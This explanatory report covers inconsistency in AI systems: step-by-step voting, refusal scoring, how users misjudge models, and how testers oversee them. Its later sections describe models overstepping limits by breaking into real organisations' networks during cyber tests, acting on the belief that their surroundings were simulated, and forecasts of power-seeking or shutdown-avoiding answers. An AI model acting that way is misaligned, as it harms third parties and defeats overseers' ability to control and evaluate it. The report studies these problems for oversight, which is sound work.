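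When a checking program is expensive to run, a system can use it less often as evidence of the model's reliability builds up. In one Sudoku experiment that Samani and Atkeson cite, a system adjusted how often it checked proposed moves and stayed nearly as accurate as if it had checked every one. They advise against ever stopping the checks completely, because without them the system can't detect when the model gets worse, for example after an update.

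### A vote at every step

Voting on the result of a long task is little use if nearly every run contains a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a vote at every step instead. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of getting them all right.

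Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and proceeded as follows:

1. A separate call to the model handles each move. It receives a general strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
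3. It repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It makes the winning move and passes the new position to the next call.

If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with this probability:

chance of a correct step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Here k is the required lead. At p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four for the same 99.9% chance.

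The system completed the puzzle without an error. It made more than three million calls to the model, since every move needed at least three. The researchers calculate that even a reasoning model that never made a mistake would have cost more, because its price per call is higher. They show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call. By their formula, calls of 10,000 moves each would have cost roughly 20,000 times as much, because few of the answers would have been entirely correct.

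The method succeeded because errors were mostly random. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. But even though the task was uniform, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers couldn't explain why a few moves were much harder than the rest.

Most work is less suited to this method. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the lab that led the research, describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer, which they could calculate in advance to measure the model's error rate. An agent that handles a customer's complaint has to work out the steps itself, and two good replies may not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this problem by having the model vote on how to split up multiplication problems.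 With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers without errors and got about 95% of six-digit problems right.

Clear steps aren't always enough, though. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the approach on a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places along a line. With 12 checkers in each group, the puzzle takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes only make the wrong choice more likely to win, and the next call starts from the wrong position with no record of how it came about. With one call per move, o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers per group.

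Their solution is to look ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. The system asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current and the previous position, and counts which move these longer answers support. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini reached 13 checkers per group. The method doesn't help if the first votes agree on a wrong move, because the system then accepts that move without looking ahead. A vote among different models might help here, since they found different moves hard.

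### Declining to answer

A system can also raise its floor by withholding answers that are probably wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

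Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so answering with confidence c scores c − 9(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c is above 90%. This works only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In Princeton's tests of agents, that quality improved least consistently.

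By the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the two developers had made different choices about when a model should refuse to answer. OpenAI (2025) asked the models for facts about real people and answers to difficult trivia questions, with web browsing turned off. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more false statements.

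On the trivia questions, the two Claude models avoided many errors by refusing to answer, but the answers they did give were right about as often as o3's. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets half right, while another refuses 70 and gets half of the other 30 right. With one point per right answer and no penalty for errors, they score 50 and 15. If each error also loses 9 points, they score −400 and −120. A model that answered only the 50 questions it could get right would score 50 either way.

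These models are more than a year old. OpenAI notes that models do extremely well on such questions when they can browse the web, so a search tool may raise the floor on factual questions more than a better refusal policy would.

DMAIC-Bench has newer results on a related decision, whether an agent should stop or change course when its data don't justify the next step. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with an added note that a justified stop would count as completing the task and that continuing on an invalid basis would receive no credit, which is similar to the scoring change Kalai and colleagues recommend. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on the 52 decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% on the 248 where it should have continued, so it gained about 29 correct decisions and lost about 37. The note is worth adding only if continuing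 with bad data is worse than interrupting valid work.

Even when allowed to stop, 12 of the 13 models made the right decision less than half the time when they should have stopped or switched. In a follow-up on 32 tasks, the researchers instead stated the statistical rules in the instructions. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on stop-or-switch decisions by 25 points and barely affected its other decisions. But it lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 42 points on decisions where it should have continued. A company therefore can't assume that instructions that work for one model will work for the next.

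KnowNo, a robot-planning system that Samani and Atkeson describe, sets a cutoff from data instead of relying on instructions. A language model lists possible next actions and scores each one. The developers use examples with known right answers to set the cutoff so that the right action passes at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. That rate holds only if new instructions resemble the examples. It is also an average, so the robot could still fail every time on a rare type of instruction.

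### Control over sampling and output

Customers can use these methods only as far as the developer's interface allows. An opinion article republished by O'Reilly argues that developers withhold several features that would make systems more reliable:

- Token probabilities can show in a single run that a model was almost equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". Without them, a customer has to run the model many times to find out. When the article appeared, Google provided the 20 most likely options for each token, OpenAI provided none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic had never provided any.
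- The model's full reasoning can help a customer find out why a run failed. All three companies provided only summaries.
- Prefilling lets a customer write the start of the model's answer, for example to prevent a long preamble. Anthropic removed this feature with its Claude 4.6 models.

Developers set these limits because competitors could use probabilities and full reasoning to train imitations, and attackers can use prefilled text to get around a model's safeguards. According to the article, these risks are real, but developers could manage them in other ways.

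Most developers let customers force a model's output into JSON, a standard data format, by blocking any token that would break the format. This prevents formatting errors completely, but the contents can still be wrong. The O'Reilly article suggests extending the technique to other rules, such as allowing only legal chess moves, but the model could still lose by choosing bad legal moves.

Forcing the format may also hide a useful warning. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, badly formatted answers were often a sign that the model was confused. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired these answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

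Temperature control involves a similar trade-off. Voting helps only if the votes can differ, so taking five votes at temperature zero adds little to taking one. Meyerson and colleagues used temperature zero for the first vote on each move and 0.1 for the rest. The outputs of reasoning models with a fixed temperature vary enough for voting to be useful, but customers can't lower the temperature to reduce that variation.

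## How does inconsistency affect the people who use AI?

People decide when to rely on a model by generalising from the answers they have seen. If its performance is uneven, they may trust it on tasks it fails and avoid it on tasks it would do well. Experiments have found that people make both mistakes, although most used models much weaker than today's.

### What users report

Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a survey of 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. A version of Claude interviewed them over one week in December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability, which included invented facts and the work of checking for them, concerned 26.7% of users. The next most common concerns were jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

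Anthropic also looked through each interview for comments about AI's effect on decisions. It found that 22% of respondents said AI helped with decisions, while 37% complained that its unreliability got in the way. About four in five of those complaints came from experience. On the other four subjects Anthropic compared this way, including learning and saving time, more people mentioned a benefit than a harm.

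Half of the respondents mentioned saving time, but 18% described savings that were partly illusory, for example because they had to verify the output. One American called this a permanent "fact-check tax".

The survey reached only active Claude users, so it missed people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes. The interviewer also asked people directly how AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes, which invites complaints. Although unreliability was the most common concern, worry about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall opinion of AI.

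### How people predict what a model can do

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) introduced the term "human generalization function" for the way people infer from one answer how a model will do on another question. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks.

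For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict when people would change it. The predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so failures seem to affect people's expectations more than successes do.

Many of these inferences were wrong. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, a Meta model, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

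People can get more wrong answers from a more capable model if they misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. The same user may assume that the second model can do all mathematics. If the user gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is worse off with the more capable model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

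It is less certain whether this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50% likely to be right, and worst for a user who requires 99%. But at 99% the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score there mostly measures how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and it barely improves when a model gives fewer wrong answers, so GPT-4 could come last and still do less harm.

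Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that these mistakes come from "human projection", the assumption that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply as they did for a human. As a result, they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

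Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the mistake made only a small difference to the results. Over ten problems of each type, using the AI for everything would solve 13.2 on average, while the best policy would solve 14.4.

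Other studies suggest that people form a single opinion of an AI system rather than one for each task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users carried their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude may encourage this because they offer many unrelated abilities through the same interface. Morris and colleagues warn that users may see a model's impressive strengths and overestimate its floor.

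### The consultants' experiment

The 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" is the best-known evidence that uneven AI performance can harm skilled workers. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the study to mark its formal publication in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

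One set of tasks involved developing and marketing a new product, which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

The other task was a brand strategy case in which the numbers in a spreadsheet pointed to the wrong conclusion. GPT-4 missed a clue in the interview notes that was needed to find the right one.

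| Group | Correct on the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% |

GPT-4 nearly doubled the share of consultants who got the case wrong, and the share was even higher among those who had received the introduction. Many of them trusted GPT-4's analysis and followed it to the wrong answer. The introduction may have made them more confident in the tool without helping them see where it failed.

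The experiment doesn't show how often consultants encounter such tasks, because each task was meant to represent one side of the frontier. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which might well find the clue. But users of a current model still have to work out which tasks are beyond it, and they have fewer failures to learn from.

Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. The radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. A good model can therefore fail to help even experts if they can't tell when to follow it.

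### Confident wording and over-reliance

Users often have only the wording of an answer to judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can do this. Their 301 participants read models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice and trivia questions, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers themselves. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

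Participants overestimated how often the models were right, and they were worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. When the wording matched the model's confidence, for example by expressing doubt about a low-probability answer, participants' estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers.

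The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, though.

Matching wording to confidence helps only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the Princeton study of agents, this ability had improved less consistently than calibration, so matching wording to confidence may work better for some models and tasks than for others.

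*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

### Giving up after an error

The opposite mistake is to abandon a useful tool after seeing it fail, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes experiments from 2015 in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human.

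The kind of mistake can matter as well as the number. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare, had misunderstood the question. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as giving advice on where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. The other group saw answers that were equally useless but further from the question, such as a recommendation of baby food.

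Trust fell 75% more in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it. Discussing the study on the podcast Colloquy, one of the researchers said that 95% of the chatbot's answers were helpful.

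Some of this reaction may be reasonable. An answer about installing car seats suggests that a clearer question would get a useful reply, while an answer about baby food gives the parent little reason to try again. But a parent who sees only a few strange mistakes can't tell how rare they are. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early on kept underestimating it.

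*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in how much people relied on an AI tool when it failed at easy tasks rather than hard ones. The 577 participants watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought that chance was worth.

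The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of failures as long as they can learn it. A calculator, for example, is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. The failures in this experiment were all at one end of the range of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to see, whereas Dewey's misunderstandings were much harder to predict.

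Users can work around systematic failures more easily than random ones, but only if they can recognise the tasks on which the model fails.

### Checking less as errors become rarer

A user who sees fewer errors has less reason to check for them, so a larger share of the remaining errors may go unnoticed. This vigilance problem means that a higher floor can make each remaining error more harmful, but whether total harm rises depends on how much less people check. The following figures are invented to illustrate the possible outcomes.

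| Error rate | Share of errors the user catches | Unnoticed errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 3% | 50% | 15 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 |

In the second row, the model makes fewer than a third as many errors as in the first, but more errors go unnoticed. In the third row, each error is eight times as likely to go unnoticed as in the first, but fewer go unnoticed in total, and the user saves a lot of work. In the last row, the model makes so few errors that the user can stop checking and still be much better off.

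A more reliable model leaves more errors unnoticed only if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Someone who already misses half of all errors can at most double that share, so a model that makes less than half as many errors will always leave fewer unnoticed. The danger is greatest where people now check carefully, as in a hospital pharmacy, but stop checking when the model gets somewhat better.

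The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of how strongly people respond to error rates. Participants who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about their average winnings, should have bid $0.50 times that success rate.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Bid that matches the success rate | Actual average bid |
|---|---|---|
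| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants relied on the tool more when it failed less, but their bids rose by only 6 cents, while the success rates would justify a rise of 20. They may have doubted that the instructions they had to write would work, but that can't easily explain the pattern. If they had expected their instructions to work 60% of the time, the bids should have been 27, 21 and 15 cents, a range of 12 cents. In this experiment, people relied too little on the most reliable tool, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the vigilance problem.

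But bidding for a tool is different from checking its work. The lowest failure rate was also 10%, while the best models now fail on 2% to 4% of easy questions. A direct test would give people the same work at error rates from 10% down to 0.1% and count the errors they miss.

Checking a dependable model less can also be sensible, since the effort saved may outweigh the harm from the few errors that go unnoticed.

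This reasoning fails when the user applies an error rate from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's few mistakes on Humanity's First Exam may all fall in about ten families of questions, and someone who had tried only other kinds of questions would see no reason to check the model's answers in those ten. People do seem to generalise this way, so the vigilance problem is probably worse for a model with a few severe weaknesses than for one with the same number of errors spread evenly.

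One partial remedy is for the system to give advice less often. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a system by Noti and Chen that gives advice only when it is likely to help the user. People made better decisions with this system than with one that always gave advice.

### Who bears the errors

When a model's answers vary, people with the same problem can get different advice. Suppose a model tells people with certain symptoms to see a doctor urgently in 90% of runs. If two such people ask, there is an 18% chance that only one of them gets this advice. In general, the chance of unequal treatment is 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model gives the right advice. It is 50% when p is 50%, and about 2% when p is 99%. It also falls as p approaches zero, because nearly everyone then gets the same bad advice.

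Random and systematic failures spread harm differently. Suppose 1,000 people each ask ten questions and 500 of the answers, or 5%, are wrong. If the errors are random, about 40% of the people get at least one wrong answer. If the errors all fall on one kind of case, 50 people may get ten wrong answers each and everyone else none. Someone who gets a random error may discover it by asking again, but those 50 people will get the same wrong advice every time.

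Users also phrase the same question in different ways. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues varied only the wording of each question. For the least stable combination of model and question set, 47% of questions had conflicting results.

All 13 models tested got more school mathematics problems wrong, on average, when the wording varied. GPT-4.1 got 6.0% wrong in the original wording and 10.3% wrong on average across all wordings. The increase ranged from 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points across the 13 models. Some of it may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, or from models having seen the original problems in training. In either case, a pupil who describes a problem in their own words may get worse help than the benchmark score suggests.

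Having the model paraphrase the question recovered some of the lost accuracy. Users can do something similar by wording a question several ways and comparing the answers, but this takes time, and they have to know that wording matters. Morris and colleagues point out that people differ in how well they write prompts, so the same model can seem more uneven to some users than to others.

Expertise also helps people notice errors. In Anthropic's survey, people in law, finance, government and health care discussed AI's effect on decisions at nearly twice the average rate, and nearly half of the lawyers had experienced AI's unreliability first-hand. Their work may expose them to more errors, but they are also more likely to recognise a false citation or a wrong dose. A tenant who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about an eviction notice may never find out. Surveys therefore probably undercount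 the errors that reach people who can't check them.

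## What does inconsistency do to the oversight of AI?

People who oversee AI, such as government testers and developers' safety teams, have to judge a model from a limited number of runs. If the model behaves differently each time, those runs may not show its most dangerous abilities or its worst behavior. Testers need to know the ceiling when they look for dangerous abilities, because a single success may be enough to cause harm, and the floor when they check the model's safeguards and conduct.

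### Tests for dangerous abilities

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. They try to draw out the model's best performance, and they ask for the same knowledge in several wordings so that they don't miss it because of one unlucky phrasing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also turns off safeguards in its cyber tests to measure the models' maximum capability.

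These tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so the best test result is only a lower bound on the model's peak performance. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of runs. There is an 82% chance that 20 test runs will all fail, but a 95% chance that an attacker who makes 300 runs will succeed at least once. Better tools or a skilled human partner could also raise the success rate.

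OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber ability, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests of an upcoming Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and stepped up its testing of safeguards without waiting for proof.

Some testers also measure how reliable a dangerous ability is. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, which measures its ceiling. On a separate benchmark, Irregular reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tracks the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks as well as the 50% one. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the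 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate.

### Attacks that work every time

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

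By December, AISI had built Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

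Twelve successes in 12 runs don't establish perfect reliability, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. But they do show that GPT-6.2 Astra is far more dependable on this network than Claude Mythos Preview was on an easier one.

An attacker who can keep trying may not need a highly reliable model, and repeated attempts are fairly cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, each success would cost about $560 with a model that succeeds 30% of the time.

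Reliability matters more when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before they notice is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

If defenders notice half of all failures, an attacker who keeps trying until noticed gets in 46% of the time with a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts, and 97% of the time with one that succeeds on 95%. A dependable model is also more useful to someone who can't check its work. A person with instructions for a weapon may have no easy way to find out whether the instructions are right, whereas an intruder knows at once whether an attack on a network succeeded.

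The perfect score would probably not carry over to a well-run company's network. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI cautioned that the test network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to incidents. The software also lacked recent security updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

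AISI also pointed out that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The Astra models already succeed every time on Zero Energy, so their success rate there can no longer show such improvements, but their speed still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Rare misconduct in small tests

Failures matter most when testers check a model's safeguards and conduct, but a small test may not produce any. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% on such requests.

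A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 99% chance of being absent from 1,000 test runs, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion runs. Testers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and they would have to rely on an AI grader to read that many. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

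When failures are common enough to count, overseers also need to know whether they are random. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each, and the model refused 84.3% of the time. That average doesn't show whether the model had the same chance of refusing every request, or always refused some and never refused the others. In the first case, someone who asked five times would have a 57% chance of getting help at least once. In the second, asking again would make no difference.

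The Decoder describes a case of the first kind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused certain security tasks only some of the time, so its refusals offered little protection.

### Forecasts from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how likely a behaviour is in widespread use when it has not appeared in a test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single run of the query produces the behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether each query led to a bad answer. They either calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, or run the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

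The forecast then takes these steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. The highest is the top 1 in 1,000, the next is the top 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of their rarity.
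5. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test, such as the worst 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of a few simple patterns, even if the rest of the data do not. The invented figures below show how such a forecast works.

| Rarity of the query | −log p (natural logarithm) | Elicitation probability | Basis |
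|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | Forecast |

In this example, −log p halves each time the rarity increases tenfold. Almost no queries in the test produce the behaviour even 2% of the time, but the method predicts that the worst query in 100,000 will produce it more than a third of the time.

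The same forecast gives the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce it. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

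The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error, because it makes a developer think a model is safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test results instead of just the ten worst, did so 72% of the time.

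Jones and colleagues also forecast misconduct that involves no attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a product, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, their forecast of the highest probability of that answer was off by 14 percentage points on average. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

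The forecasts depend on only ten results, so another test set could produce different forecasts. They also assume that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which is least likely for attackers who adapt to the model. The researchers could check forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates a thousand times further than that.

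Running every query many times is expensive, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst. AISI has released optstop, a tool that applies a similar idea to AI tests in general. It keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

### Seven runs among 481 million

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left a connection open.

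Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases of similar severity.

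The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts scanned. Very few of the other runs gave the models the same opportunity to misbehave, so this rate doesn't measure how likely they were to take it. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

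Claude Mythos 5 rarely faced this situation, but it usually misbehaved when it did. Sampling more ordinary runs would have been an inefficient way to discover this. Testers needed to think of the situation, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its audits before release did not reveal the problem. Anthropic has since added such a test, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low".

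The 30% figure for the newer models is harder to interpret because these models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the recreated test. They might behave better on a real network, or they might again mistake it for a simulation.

Similar conduct occurs in other companies' models. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Yet it was one of the most consistent models in Li and colleagues' tests of office work, so dependable work on assigned tasks does not guarantee good conduct.

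### Audits of varied behaviour

Overseers also learn about models by reading records of their actions, which is harder when an agent takes its actions in a different order each time, as Rabanser and colleagues found agents tend to do. If each of ten steps can go two ways, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and an auditor who reads 100 runs has seen less than a tenth of them. A monitor cannot easily pick out unusual sequences if nearly every sequence is new. After an accident, investigators who repeat the task may get a harmless run and learn nothing about the cause.

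A single record can also make a model look better behaved than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Restarting a model many times from the same point, with small changes to what it sees, is one way to separate chance from cause. Anthropic did this with a Claude Mythos 5 run of 1,881 actions, adding evidence at a point early in the run that the internet connection was real. The share of new runs in which the model acknowledged that the connection might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside its permitted area in about 45% of them, the same as without the added evidence. A single transcript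 could not have shown how little the model's stated belief affected its actions.

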